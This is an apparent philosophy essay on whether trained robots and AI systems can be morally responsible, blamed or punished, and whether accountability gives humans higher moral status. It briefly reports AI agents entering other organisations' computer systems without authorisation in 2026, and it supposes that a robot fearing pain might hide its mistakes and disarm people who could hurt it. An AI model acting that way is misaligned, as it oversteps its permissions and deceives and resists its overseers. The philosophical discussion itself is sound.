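Fischer thinks that in Case 1 Plum does not act from his own way of reasoning, because the neuroscientists have interfered with it. But in Case 2 they gave him the only way of reasoning he has ever had, and Fischer sees no reason to deny that it is his. This seems right, and it would apply equally to a robot.

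### Gudmunsen and the source of an act

In *Designing responsible agents*, Gudmunsen (2025) draws on these replies to argue, against Hakli and Mäkelä, that designed agents can be responsible under every mainstream theory. How hard it is to build such an agent depends on the theory. On Frankfurt's view, the robot's mind only has to be organised in the right way, whatever its history. On a soft-line view, its makers also have to avoid the kind of influence that excuses Plum.

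*Artificial Moral Agency*, a doctoral thesis by Gudmunsen (2023) that defends a soft-line view, shows how demanding this can be. Gudmunsen borrows the idea of a causal source from Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias. Many things help to cause an act, but its source is the one with the strongest and most stable connection to it. If you decide to go home, you will probably go home in a wide range of circumstances, and if you decide to stay, you probably won't. Your decision is therefore the source of your going home, unless a determined kidnapper would have taken you there anyway. Gudmunsen adds that only other agents can take responsibility away from you. On his condition, you are not responsible for an act if its source is something another agent did.

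This condition would excuse Plum in Case 2 and Ernie, but not the average nurse. Her parents chose to have a child, but chance and evolution settled her genes, and no one person's actions explain most of what she does. A woman indoctrinated from birth by a cult might fail the condition. Gudmunsen thinks all present artificial systems fail it, including those that learn from data, because their designers' work is the source of most of what they do. He thinks engineers would do better to let artificial agents evolve.

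The condition has an odd consequence, which Gudmunsen accepts. Suppose a freak electrical field changes Beth's values in exactly the way the brainwashers did. Because no agent caused the change, she counts as autonomous. But she lost her old values just as suddenly as she did when she was brainwashed, and had just as little say in it. If brainwashing excuses her, the electrical field should presumably excuse her too.

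His verdict on trained systems is also doubtful. He reasons that designers would have adjusted their design to suit different conditions, as someone designing a golf ball for the moon would choose a heavier material, so their purpose explains the result better than anything else does. This is true of golf balls, and probably of a robot's general kindness, but it is much less clear for a particular decision in a situation nobody foresaw. A patient might ask the robot not to tell her son that she is dying, and the robot might weigh her wishes against his and agree to her request. Its own deliberation may well be more strongly connected to what it does than anything its makers did years earlier.

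### Companies and machines

People blame companies as well as individuals. If a chemicals company poisons a river to save money, its customers may boycott it, even though nobody thinks the company itself has feelings. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, asks whether we should treat intelligent machines the same way. People create both companies and machines for a purpose, and both work out how to achieve it. A company's policies and voting procedures correspond to a machine's rules and algorithms.

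Courtenage thinks the comparison fails because a machine's design determines what it wants as well as what it can do. He agrees with Frankfurt that you may be to blame for harming your neighbour even if someone has secretly removed your alternatives. But if that person has tampered with your mind so that you can't conceive of sparing her, you are not to blame, even though you feel free. Kane calls this covert nonconstraining control, and Courtenage argues that every machine is permanently under it. Popa similarly argues in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that AI systems cannot be morally responsible because they depend on the human goals and values in their design.

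A company's founders design it too, but Courtenage thinks this doesn't rule out its responsibility, because a company consists of people. Its board members have wills that the founders did not design, and they can rewrite its rules based on their own beliefs. A machine has users and developers, but they are not parts of it. Being able to rewrite its own code would not make the machine responsible, because it would evaluate each change by standards that came from its original design.

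Hakli and Mäkelä draw the opposite conclusion from the same fact. They think it would be unfair to hold a company itself responsible, because its members always control it. They even regard robots as more independent than companies, since a robot can at some point act without continuous human control. Human membership is therefore awkward evidence for Courtenage's view, because to the extent that a company's freedom is really its board's freedom, it is more natural to blame the board.

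His objection to machines that rewrite themselves also proves too much, because it would apply to people as well. A teenager who questions her upbringing has to start with standards she got from it. If that doesn't make her a victim of manipulation, it is unclear why starting with standards it was given should make a machine one.

Courtenage allows one exception. If designers give a robot only the general aim of making people happy, and leave it to learn from happy people how to do this, he thinks this "weak" design might leave the robot enough freedom to be responsible. He doesn't say how weak the design must be, but the exception implies that responsibility depends on how much the design determines, rather than on whether somebody designed the robot.

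### Programmers, laboratories and parents

A programmer, a laboratory and two parents might each want the robot, model or daughter they shape to be honest with patients. The programmer writes a rule that forbids the robot to assert anything its records show to be false. The laboratory trains its model on many examples of honest answers, asks people to rate the model's answers, and adjusts it to make highly rated answers more likely. Nobody at the laboratory writes the value into the model, and nobody can be sure exactly what it has learned. The parents set their daughter a good example and scold her when she lies, but she is also shaped by her own temperament and by friends and teachers they did not choose.

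All three makers intend the result, so intention can't be what makes the daughter responsible and the robots not. Robyn Waller defends a narrower view, that we deserve less praise or blame for an act if someone else effectively intended it and intervened to bring it about. Her view would distinguish Ernie from most children. But Gudmunsen points out that Diana might also change Mary's values as a side effect she foresaw but did not intend. Mary would be just as much a victim of manipulation as if Diana had intended the change, so we can learn very little about an agent from its maker's intentions.

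The makers differ more in how precisely they control the outcome. Diana foresees a single act thirty years ahead, while parents are often glad if their child turns out roughly as they hoped. The programmer is closer to Diana, and the laboratory is somewhere in between. But precision alone doesn't seem to matter either. If some parents were so skilled that all their children became scrupulously honest, we would admire the parents, but we would still give the children credit for telling the truth.

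We might stop if we learned that the parents had frightened their daughter so badly that she could never again consider telling a lie, even to a murderer who asked where her brother was hiding. Her honesty would then look more like a phobia than a virtue, because she couldn't revise the value or even see when something else was more important. A gentler upbringing could have made her just as predictable without taking away those abilities.

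The programmer's robot does badly on this test because, if its rule is fixed, no experience with patients will lead it to question the rule. The daughter does well, unless her parents terrified her. The laboratory's robot could go either way, since training might produce a rigid habit or a value that the robot understands and can reconsider.

The test creates a difficulty for anyone who wants a robot that is both responsible and reliably good. A robot that can revise its kindness might become less kind, so a careful company has a reason to remove that ability, even though it is what would make the kindness the robot's own. The two aims can still be compatible. Under Mele's definition, people can be responsible for values they can no longer change if they brought this about themselves. For example, someone may become so honest through years of reflection and effort that she can no longer lie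 for gain, and a robot might do the same. But its makers would first have to accept the risk that it changes for the worse, and a care home may reasonably not want to use the robot during that time.

### What to look for in trained models

Whether a trained model can revise its values is partly a question for experiment. The theory of reinforcement learning doesn't settle it, although step 3 of Hakli and Mäkelä's argument may suggest that it does. Designers use reward to adjust the model during training, but the finished model need not have reward as its goal, just as a child given sweets for telling the truth need not grow up to value honesty for the sake of sweets. We would have to find out what the model values and how firmly.

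Investigators could give the robot a good argument against something its training taught it, such as always telling relatives the whole truth, and an equally fluent but bad argument against something else it was taught. If it changed its mind in both cases, it would be suggestible rather than reflective. If it never changed its mind, it might be unable to shed its values. The best evidence that it had revised a value would be that it accepted the good argument, rejected the bad one and then behaved differently with relatives it had not met before.

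The change would also have to last. In many language models, the numbers set during training stay the same while people use the model. A robot built on one might agree that it had been too blunt, then be just as blunt the next day because it had no record of the conversation. It would have reconsidered a value without shedding it. A robot with a lasting memory, or one that could choose some of its own further training, would come closer to Mele's idea of an agent who can bring about the conditions for her own change.

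A harder problem is that training can make a model seem open-minded when it isn't. To test for this, a laboratory could train two models on the same facts but with opposite values on a disputed question, such as whether a carer should ever deceive a patient with dementia for the patient's own good, and then give both the same cases and arguments to consider. If their views moved closer together, the reasons they considered had probably helped change them. If each model only produced cleverer defences of the values it was trained on, that would support Hakli and Mäkelä.

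Researchers would need to compare the results with those for people, who might not do very well. Many adults keep their parents' religion and politics and get better at defending them with age. We still hold them responsible for how they act on those beliefs, so it would be unfair to excuse a robot merely because it seldom changed its mind.

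## Can a robot be blamed or punished?

Suppose the care robot's values are its own, so its design doesn't excuse it. The daughter of the patient who got the harmful dose angrily tells the robot what it has done to her father. She could blame a nurse this way, but she could only shout at a bed. Whether her words to the robot count as blame depends on what people are doing when they hold one another responsible.

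### Resentment and when we give it up

In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), P. F. Strawson argued that holding people responsible rests on feelings such as resentment and gratitude, which he called reactive attitudes. If someone treads on your hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but you resent only the contempt. *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals*, a book on the essay, explains that these attitudes respond to the quality of a person's will. We feel resentment when someone shows us ill will, indignation when he shows it to others, and guilt when we have shown it ourselves. Frustration and disappointment don't depend on anyone's will, since we can also feel them about things like the weather.

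Sometimes we stop resenting a person because we learn that we misread what he did. He may have stepped on your hand without knowing it was there, or because somebody pushed him. In other cases we change our view of the person himself. Teaching material from The Open University distinguishes people who are temporarily not themselves from people such as children and addicts, whom we excuse because of who or how they are. Strawson thought it appropriate to take an "objective attitude" towards people in the second group, which means managing, treating or training them instead of quarrelling with them. Engineers usually take this attitude to robots. When a robot gives the wrong dose, they look for the fault and repair it.

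Strawson argued that determinism gives us no reason to take the objective attitude to everyone, because it doesn't imply that everyone acts in ignorance or is abnormal. Some readers think he meant that we are psychologically incapable of giving up resentment altogether. Others think he meant that nobody can criticise the whole practice of holding people responsible using ideas that belong to it. *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals* questions both readings, and neither would help much in deciding whether robots can be blamed. People can easily live without resenting robots, and we can ask whether robots belong in the practice without questioning the practice as a whole.

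Cross (2015), in *Can Morality Be Computed*, argues that once we feel gratitude or resentment towards machines, we can be said to regard them as morally responsible. She thinks there would then be little point in asking whether we ought to, because we would be unable to feel otherwise. But resentment can be mistaken, as when you resent a colleague for an insulting note that someone else wrote. The daughter's anger is appropriate only if the robot had some regard for her father and failed to show it, or should have had some. A robot that gives out tablets by a timer has no regard for anyone, though one with the moral cognition that List describes might.

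### The responsibility gap

If the robot is not a fit target for blame, we would expect to find a human who is. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that this becomes harder as machines learn and act with less human control, and he called the result a responsibility gap. Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, sets out the reasoning roughly as follows:

1. Only moral agents can be morally responsible, and present AI systems are not moral agents.
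2. A human is responsible for a harm only if she could control and foresee it.
3. A machine that acts on its own interferes with people's ability to control or foresee what it does.
4. So when such a machine causes harm, there may be nobody who is responsible, although it seems that somebody ought to be.

A responsibility gap can arise even when everyone has acted as well as we could reasonably ask. This distinguishes it from what philosophers call the problem of many hands, where so many people contribute to a harm that it is hard to say who should answer for what. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, for example, investigators pointed to design errors, human errors, poor training and organisational culture, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

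Robert Sparrow gave the best-known example in "Killer Robots" (2007). An autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. A human pilot who did this would face a charge of war crimes. Sparrow thinks there are problems with blaming anyone here:

- **The programmers** may have warned the army that the aircraft could choose the wrong targets, and its choices went beyond anything they predicted.
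- **The commanding officer** did not fully determine what the aircraft would do. She may have sent it only to observe.
- **The aircraft** is not a fit subject of punishment unless it can suffer.

Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unjust, because the least we owe our enemies is that someone should accept responsibility for their deaths.

Step 3 is open to doubt because people can be at fault for relying on a machine. In 1988, the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for a military aircraft, killing all 290 people on board. The crews of two nearby ships had identified the airliner correctly, but their captains didn't dispute the mistake because they thought the Vincennes's automated defence system gave its crew better information. In a case like this, we can ask whether people should have checked, even if none of them understood how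 the system worked.

Köhler thinks we can assign responsibility in such cases as we already do when people use animals as instruments. He grants that present AI systems are agents, but minimal ones that act under human supervision, as animals do. He rejects Nyholm's suggestion that humans and machines are collaborators, because he doubts that present machines have the capacities collaboration requires. On his view, the manager of the care home is responsible for the robot much as a farmer is responsible for a sheepdog.

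This works well when the farmer could have expected trouble. But if a dog that has been gentle for years suddenly bites a child, the farmer may have done nothing wrong, and then nobody is to blame. Most people would call that a terrible accident, not an injustice. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller take a similar view of military robots. If engineers rightly build a bridge to survive the worst rain in 500 years and an even worse storm destroys it, no one is to blame. Simpson and Müller think it is acceptable for armies to use autonomous robots if the robots put civilians at less risk than human soldiers would and engineers have reduced the risk as far as they can.

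The philosopher Zac Cogley, in The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, objects that the same test would excuse soldiers. A better-trained battalion might be safer for civilians than the one before it, but if one of its members committed a war crime, we would still ask whether she deserved blame. This is a good objection if the robot chooses its targets as she does, but otherwise the bridge is the better comparison. A responsibility gap is therefore most troubling when a machine is too much of an agent for us to call what it did an accident, but not enough of one to blame.

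Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023), in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, argue that nobody should give a machine of this kind freedom of action. They would give it only to a being that recognises the same right in others and is open to blame or punishment if it undermines their rights, and they think autonomous machines fail this test. On this view, the home's mistake was letting the robot choose doses unsupervised, even if every dose up to that evening was correct.

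### Danaher's retribution gap

In 2016, the philosopher John Danaher described a different gap, between people's desire for punishment and the available targets. He cites psychological evidence that people who suffer harm look for a culprit who deserves punishment. He expects robots will not seem to deserve it, so the desire for retribution will go unsatisfied. People might then turn on a scapegoat, such as a programmer who did nothing wrong. Danaher also thinks that many unpunished harms could lead people to take justifications of punishment other than retribution more seriously, which free will sceptics would welcome.

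*Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* replies that retributive intuitions can't justify punishing anyone when no one is clearly to blame. It supports this with a debunking argument, which tries to undermine an intuition by explaining where it comes from. But we can accept the conclusion without that argument, because the daughter's understandable wish to see someone suffer for the dose is not evidence that the programmer did anything wrong.

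### Blaming a robot that feels no pain

Cogley thinks the robot itself could be the culprit. He argues that human social life is too unpredictable for a machine that follows fixed rules, so a robot that works among people will have to learn from their criticism. It will also make mistakes, so it needs what he calls machine guilt, an internal state that represents what the robot did wrong and how serious it was, and changes which actions the robot treats as acceptable. This state doesn't have to be conscious or unpleasant. Cogley expects engineers could avoid creating pain by leaving out the mechanisms that produce it in animals. He also expects each robot to have moral abilities in only one area, just as AlphaGo plays Go but not chess.

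Cogley's argument that such a robot would deserve blame depends on what blame is for. Its functions include judging that an act was wrong and telling the wrongdoer so, in the hope that she will acknowledge it. Cogley holds that someone deserves blame when these functions are appropriately directed at her. A robot could meet this condition if it did something wrong, responded to criticism with machine guilt and told people that it was changing. Altehenger and Menges also think we should decide whether to blame AI systems based on the functions of blame, and they argue that blaming them could serve several valuable ones.

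Cogley treats punishment in the same way. People defend punishing humans because it deters others, restores trust, expresses condemnation or teaches a lesson, and he thinks punishing robots could do all of this. He accepts that punishment must, by definition, harm the person punished, so he calls his proposal "punishment*". It means doing to a robot what we do to human wrongdoers, such as disabling it in a way that expresses condemnation. Humans may need the pain of guilt to learn. Cogley thinks it is better if a robot can learn without pain, and he faults us if we would miss the pain because we enjoy hurting wrongdoers.

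This is a good answer to anyone who finds blaming a robot absurd, but it doesn't show that the robot would deserve blame in premise 1's sense, which doesn't depend on what blaming it would achieve. Much of Cogley's case is that blame would be useful, and that supports something closer to the forward-looking responsibility that sceptics accept.

The robot's acknowledgement may also mean very little. A bank's website can display a message saying that it charged a customer twice and has corrected the error, but nobody thinks the website has owned up to anything. An acknowledgement would mean something to the daughter only if the robot understood what the dose had done to her father and why that mattered. Cogley's robot is sensitive to moral considerations in its own area of work, but he doesn't show that machine guilt would give it this understanding.

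Disabling a robot as punishment* also doesn't correct its program, which the home needs to do. If the home runs ten robots on the same program, the other nine would make the same mistake, and the disabled one has no chance to do better. Cogley admits that designers could build robots that correct themselves as soon as someone tells them they have done wrong. Punishing* those robots would mainly benefit the humans watching.

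### Does punishment have to hurt?

Sparrow accepts that an advanced robot might have goals and that we could frustrate them by locking it up or destroying it. He denies that this would be punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that would trouble our consciences if we found out it was innocent. This is a useful test. If the home disabled the wrong robot by mistake and nobody owed it an apology, disabling the right one would be more like scrapping a faulty lift than punishing a nurse.

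An unconscious robot could pass Sparrow's test only if it could suffer without experiencing anything. Brady, in *Why We Should Be Experientialists about Suffering*, argues that suffering has to be an experience. His opponents think that a person can suffer because something has damaged her, even if she never feels the damage. If they are right, a robot might suffer when engineers take it apart, but it would then be hard to explain why a car doesn't suffer when it is scrapped.

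Companies are a harder problem for Sparrow, because courts fine them as punishment even though they feel nothing. He could reply that a fine hurts the people who own or work for the company. A robot has no shareholders or staff, so if it feels nothing, punishing it hurts no one, except perhaps the owner who has to replace it.

Sparrow's test, however, applies to punishment and not to every kind of blame. A colleague can tell a nurse that she acted wrongly without wanting her to suffer, and the nurse can take the criticism seriously while staying calm. A robot that understood such criticism might deserve this kind of blame even if nobody could punish it.

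### The defence of artificial suffering

Engineers could meet Sparrow's condition by building robots that suffer. *In defense of artificial suffering*, an article in *Philosophical Studies*, argues that they should do more research towards this. It suggests that suffering might be essential if machines are to have human-like ethics, might close the retribution gap, and might give humans a way to control superintelligent robots that could otherwise threaten our survival.

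In *Artificial suffering*, Metzinger (2021) calls for a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so.

The claim about ethics is the most promising part of the defence. A being that had never suffered might know that people avoid pain without seeing why it matters. But *Functionally Effective Conscious AI Without Suffering* (2020) examines whether a conscious system could learn and behave well without suffering, and how to build one. If this is possible, moral understanding might not need suffering either. People who can't feel physical pain can still learn that it is wrong to burn someone, although they may have learned this from other kinds of distress.

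Closing the retribution gap is a much worse reason to build robots that can suffer. Being able to suffer would make a robot punishable but not guilty. A dog's ability to suffer doesn't make it deserve punishment for biting. If a robot wouldn't deserve blame without the capacity for pain, adding that capacity would only let angry people hurt it.

*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* argues that the developers of Emma, an imaginary AI shaped to serve them, plausibly wrong her when they use painful stimuli to discourage certain behaviour. Causing suffering is sometimes justified, as when medical treatment hurts a patient to prevent something worse, but it is doubtful that all of Emma's suffering is like this. Preventing human extinction might justify a great deal of pain, but only if pain worked better than the alternatives, and it might not, because a robot that feared pain would have a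 reason to hide its mistakes and disarm anyone who could hurt it.

Sparrow also points out that armies want robots so they can avoid risking soldiers, and that they gain much less if the robots can suffer and their suffering also counts. The same is true of a care home that buys a robot to spare its nurses.

### Do people blame robots?

In a study by Peter Kahn and colleagues (2012), 40 students each played an item-finding game with a humanoid robot called Robovie as the judge. Every student found at least the seven items needed to win, but Robovie insisted that they had found only five. According to Cogley, 65% of the students later held Robovie accountable to some degree. None held a vending machine accountable, and most held humans fully accountable. The experimenters were controlling Robovie from out of sight, but 71% of the students thought it was acting entirely on its own.

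In *When Do Robots Have Free Will?*, Eddy Nahmias, Corey Allen and Bradley Loveall used descriptions of humanoid robots to study how people attribute free will. People who thought a robot could have conscious feelings, particularly emotions, also tended to think it had free will. This fits Shepherd's earlier result that people attribute free will only to robots they presume to be conscious.

Blame may not depend on consciousness in the same way. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) gave 513 Americans a story in which "Jarvis" uses a fertiliser that pollutes groundwater. Jarvis was a human employee, a company or a robot able to make its own decisions. Jarvis either knew about the pollution or didn't, and either many people fell ill or heavy rain prevented any harm. Each participant read one of the twelve resulting versions and answered questions on seven-point scales. The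 table gives each factor's effect as partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation in answers that the factor explains once the effects of the other factors are set aside.

| Factor | Effect on wrongness | Effect on blame |
|---|---|---|
| Whether Jarvis knew | 0.189 | 0.219 |
| Whether Jarvis was a human, a company or a robot | 0.001 | 0.038 |
| Whether anyone came to harm | 0.018 | 0.002 |

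People's judgments depended far more on what Jarvis knew than on whether Jarvis was a human, a company or a robot. They blamed the company about as much as the human, and the robot somewhat less. Stuart and Kneer also tested whether people meant literally that the robot "knew", by letting them say instead that it "had information". Participants didn't prefer this wording for the robot any more than for the human. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had already read that Jarvis knew, in a story that called the robot "he".

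Surprisingly, people blamed the robot less when its action made people ill than when it did no harm. Stuart and Kneer suggest that after a real disaster, people may look for a human who is truly responsible, as if to close a responsibility gap. The effect needs further testing, because each version had only about 43 readers, and the difference was barely significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = 0.047) and not significant when it didn't (p = 0.078). If the effect is real, it is a problem for Cogley, whose robots learn from blame and would get the mildest criticism for their worst mistakes.

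Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people blame machines more or less than humans. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) cites a study by Awad and colleagues, in which people blamed an automated driver less than the human who shared the driving when both made mistakes, and one by Franklin and colleagues, in which people blamed automated drivers more. The paper's own experiment compares how mock jurors divide fault for harm involving generative AI when they can assign the AI a share and when they can't. This is close to the choice real jurors face, since they can't make an AI system pay damages.

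Stuart and Kneer acknowledge that none of these experiments can establish whether robots are blameworthy. The students who blamed Robovie were wrong about who had cheated them, no matter how many people shared their mistake. Stuart and Kneer reply that blame is a social practice, so if enough people blame machines, this will eventually matter morally and legally. It might well change the law, but medieval courts executed pigs for murder and once condemned a rooster for laying an egg, and these verdicts didn't make the animals guilty. The findings are more useful for predicting whom people will blame, and so for protecting programmers from becoming scapegoats.

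### Who has answered so far

In 2026, companies' AI agents entered other organisations' computer systems without authorisation. The companies answered for what the agents did, for example at an Australian parliamentary hearing in October. We would expect this if Köhler is right that people answer for the agents they use as instruments.

A company can answer in this way even if none of its employees deserves blame. An executive can explain what happened, compensate the victims and promise changes, even if nobody at the company intended or foresaw the harm. Sparrow asked that someone accept responsibility for what a machine does, and an executive can do that without being guilty of anything. A victim who wants a culprit punished may still be dissatisfied.

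## Does accountability give humans a higher moral status?

So far, companies have been held accountable for what their AI agents did. Suppose this never changes, because only humans have the free will that accountability requires. Premises 1 to 3 of the status argument would then be true. Premise 4 is that accountability gives a being a higher moral status.

We don't need premise 4 to rank humans above robots that feel and want nothing, because such robots have no interests to weigh against ours. The premise matters only if robots have interests. Suppose the care robot can feel pain but isn't accountable. A worn joint hurts it as much as a bad tooth hurts one of the nurses, and the home can pay to treat only one of them today. According to premise 4, the nurse's pain counts for more because she, unlike the robot, can deserve blame.

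### Making claims and keeping promises

In "The Nature and Value of Rights" (1970), the philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined Nowheresville, a world whose people are kind to one another but have no idea that anyone has a right to anything. When others treat them badly, they don't think to complain that they had a claim to better treatment. Feinberg thought they would lack a kind of self-respect, and he suggested that human dignity may simply be the recognisable ability to assert claims. Stephen Darwall, in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), links dignity to accountability more directly. In his view, people have the authority to make demands of one another and are answerable to one another for meeting them.

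If a nurse promises a patient to come back at six, he can remind her, complain if she doesn't come, forgive her or release her from the promise. By promising, the nurse has made it wrong for her to go home at half past five, which she was free to do before. A dog may be hungry at six, but it can't do any of these things.

These powers are valuable, and beings that aren't accountable lack most of them. But having them doesn't make anyone's interests, such as avoiding pain, matter more. A surgeon needs an adult patient's own consent to operate, whereas a baby's parents consent on the baby's behalf. The adult can also give up some of her protection, for example by volunteering for a risky trial. Yet a surgeon who operated for no good reason would wrong the baby at least as seriously as the adult.

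A defender of premise 4 might answer that accountable beings earn extra consideration. The nurse has to keep her promises even when she would rather go home, and others may rebuke her if she doesn't, so it seems fair to give her interests more weight than those of a being without that burden. But if the care robot can feel pain and still gives up its own comfort for its patients every night, it carries much of the same burden, and it makes the sacrifice more reliably than she does.

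### The free will defence

Premise 4 might instead rest on the value of being free to do wrong. Philosophers of religion have examined this idea closely, because many believers use it to explain why God allows evil.

Mackie (1955), in *Evil and Omnipotence*, argues that nobody can consistently believe that God is omnipotent, that God is wholly good and that evil exists. A good being eliminates evil as far as it can, and an omnipotent being has no limits on what it can do, so if such a God existed there would be no evil. Plantinga, in *The Free Will Defence*, replies that a world of free creatures who do some evil but more good is more valuable than a world of "quasi-automata" who always do right because they can't do otherwise. God can't make free creatures do only what is right, because then they would not do it freely.

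The quasi-automata are much like the robots in the status argument, which behave better than we do but aren't free. If Plantinga is right about value, a world of fallible nurses could be better than one in which flawless robots did all the nursing.

Mackie thought God could have made beings who act freely and always do right. He argued that if a person can freely choose the good on one occasion, there is no contradiction in their freely choosing it on every occasion. Making such beings would, in his view, obviously be better than making either automata or people who sometimes do wrong. He thought anyone who replies that freedom requires some wrong choices must mean by "freedom" that choices are random and do not come from a person's character, and he saw no reason to value freedom of that kind.

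Plantinga answers that Mackie's proposal is ambiguous. It might mean that God creates free people and causes them always to do right, which is impossible because they would not then be free. Or it might mean that God creates free people who, as it turns out, always do right, which is possible but up to them. Plantinga imagines that God wants to create a man called Smith who is free to do a certain wrong act but never does it. Suppose that Smith would do it if God left him free. God then can't create the Smith he wants, even though such a man is logically possible, because he could prevent the wrong act only by taking away Smith's freedom.

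This reply assumes that nobody can be both free and causally determined, which Antony Flew, a compatibilist, denied. Plantinga thought the disagreement was only about a word, so he offered to let Flew keep "free" and to use "unfettered" for actions that are both free in Flew's sense and undetermined. He could then say that a world with good and bad unfettered actions is better than one with only good, fettered ones. This avoids the argument about the word but makes the claim about value harder to accept. A nurse who sits with a dying patient out of kindness does something admirable. It isn't clear why her action would be better if, with exactly the same character and thoughts, she might have walked out.

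A libertarian about free will can still doubt that valuable freedom must include the freedom to do wrong. Cohen (2025), in *The opposition of omnibenevolence towards evil*, accepts that free will requires indeterminism but argues that "morally innocent" freedom is valuable too. A person has this freedom when she can choose between actions that are neither wrong nor obligatory, as a nurse can when deciding which songs to play on the ward. Cohen thinks freedom is valuable because it gives people authorship of their lives, and choosing songs does this just as well as choosing whether to steal. Even if a free act of duty is worth twice as much as an innocent one, God could make up the loss by creating twice as many innocent creatures. This proposal fails only if no number of innocent acts could equal one free act of duty, which is hard to believe.

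If Cohen is right, engineers could give a robot a valuable kind of freedom without making it able to do wrong. But premise 4 has a more basic problem, which is that Plantinga compares the value of whole worlds, not of the beings in them. A world with great music is probably better than one without it, and that may be a good reason to train musicians, but it doesn't follow that a musician's pain matters more than anyone else's. Similarly, the value of free action might give God a reason to create free beings, but it doesn't settle how we should treat a free being and an unfree one that already exist and are both in pain.

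### The God Machine

Mackie also asked why God should not leave people alone when they choose well and intervene when he sees them beginning to choose badly. Savulescu and Persson (2012), in *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine*, imagined a computer that does this for the worst crimes. It monitors everybody's thoughts and can change them within nanoseconds without anyone noticing. If someone is about to decide to murder, rape or torture, the machine makes him change his mind or forget the idea. It doesn't stop him from stealing a bicycle, because Savulescu and Persson think interfering with freedom is bad in itself and can be justified only by preventing something worse.

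They were arguing with John Harris, who had criticised proposals to make people morally better with drugs or genetic engineering. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, Harris (2010) argued that the only reliable methods are old ones, such as education and parental supervision, or ways of improving people's thinking in general. He also warned that the new methods threatened the "freedom to fall". The phrase comes from John Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says he made man able to stand "though free to fall".

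In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) reply that the machine would restrict people's freedom only slightly. Harris had compared someone who can't decide to do wrong to a man in a room that he doesn't know is locked. The man isn't free to leave, but Persson and Savulescu answer that if he decides to stay, he stays freely, because the lock plays no part in his decision. Like Frankfurt's nurse, a woman who never considers murder would deserve as much credit as she would without the machine.

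Harris (2016) answers in *Moral Blindness* that people can lose something valuable without ever finding out. He imagines that officials secretly cancel your passport. You never try to travel, but you were proud of being free to go, and you now wrongly believe you still are. In another case, a seriously ill woman keeps a lethal dose of painkillers in case her suffering becomes unbearable, and the machine replaces them with sugar pills. He also asks whether losing his Italian in his sleep would harm him if he died before he next tried to speak it.

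These examples show that an option can be worth having even if nobody takes it. But travelling, speaking Italian and, arguably, ending one's own life are things people have a right to do. Nobody has a right to torture a child, so it is hard to see how the machine wrongs anyone by taking that option away. Persson and Savulescu make a similar point about autonomy. They quote Ivan in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, who tells his brother about parents who abuse their small daughter and asks why anyone should need to know good and evil if a child must suffer so much for it. They think the value of the parents' freedom is tiny compared with the harm to the girl.

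Harris also thinks nobody could trust the machine. It might conclude that the pleasures of sight and sex lead people into temptation, and arrange for all future children to be born without either. Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review what the machine prevents, though it would always prevent torture and the killing of innocent people. Harris's worry is a strong reason not to build a God Machine, but it doesn't show that the freedom to do terrible things is valuable.

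There may be a better reason to value it. Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, suggests that Harris cares whether our decisions affect what happens. With the machine, your neighbour survives whether you decide to spare her or begin to decide to kill her, so her survival no longer depends on your choice. In Harris's view, you are then not responsible for her survival. Pugh thinks this answers part of Persson and Savulescu's case, but that Harris still has to explain why such responsibility matters more than preventing the crimes the machine would stop.

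Both sides discuss how good freedom is for the people who have it and how much others should suffer to preserve it, but neither gives a reason to think that free people count for more. A God Machine that blocked every wrong choice, however small, would test that idea. If Harris is right, people under this machine would no longer be responsible for behaving well, and they would do nothing wrong that we could blame them for. Premise 4 then implies that their moral status would fall when someone switched the machine on. But it would be absurd to say that a nurse's toothache counted for less from then on.

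A defender could say that she still has the capacity for wrongdoing and the machine only blocks it. But we can change the example so that the machine has watched over her since birth and she never developed the capacity. She is kind, she loves her family and she is frightened of the dentist. It still seems wrong to give her less pain relief than her grandmother, who grew up before the machine existed.

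### Infants and people with severe disabilities

Some real people also lack the capacity for wrongdoing, including infants and some people with severe cognitive disabilities. Yet on the commonsense view they have full moral status. Defenders of premise 4 have three main replies, and each has consequences for robots.

According to the first reply, a baby has full status because she has the potential to become accountable. But people don't usually get a status just because they may qualify for it later. A medical student may become a doctor, but she can't write prescriptions yet. The reply also doesn't explain why a patient whose disability is permanent would have full status. And if potential is enough, the care robot may qualify too, since engineers might be able to install a better mind next year. A defender can say that a baby develops by herself, whereas the robot would need someone else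 to change it. That excludes a robot that needs an upgrade, but not one that starts out knowing very little and learns to tell right from wrong as children do.

The second reply, which covers permanent disability, is that people have full status because they belong to a kind whose typical members are accountable. A woman who will never understand a promise has full status because humans typically can understand one. But this makes her status depend on what other people can do, and it has strange results for robots. Suppose engineers build the first accountable robot in a world of ten million simple ones. Robots typically can't be accountable, so this one would lack full status even though it had the same abilities that give a typical human full status. If its kind is instead "robots running this program", then once most of them were accountable, a faulty copy that couldn't be accountable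 would have full status. A robot belongs to many kinds, and nothing in the reply determines which of them matters.

Someone might say that the relevant kind is biological. DeGrazia (2022), in *Robots with Moral Status?*, expects a "new speciesism" that denies moral status to artificial beings whatever they are like. He also warns against "biologism", the view that merely being alive gives a being higher status. People may find biologism plausible because a corpse lacks the status of a living person. DeGrazia answers that a corpse lacks it because it has no mental life. If he were convinced that a dead body could feel, he would think it had moral status.

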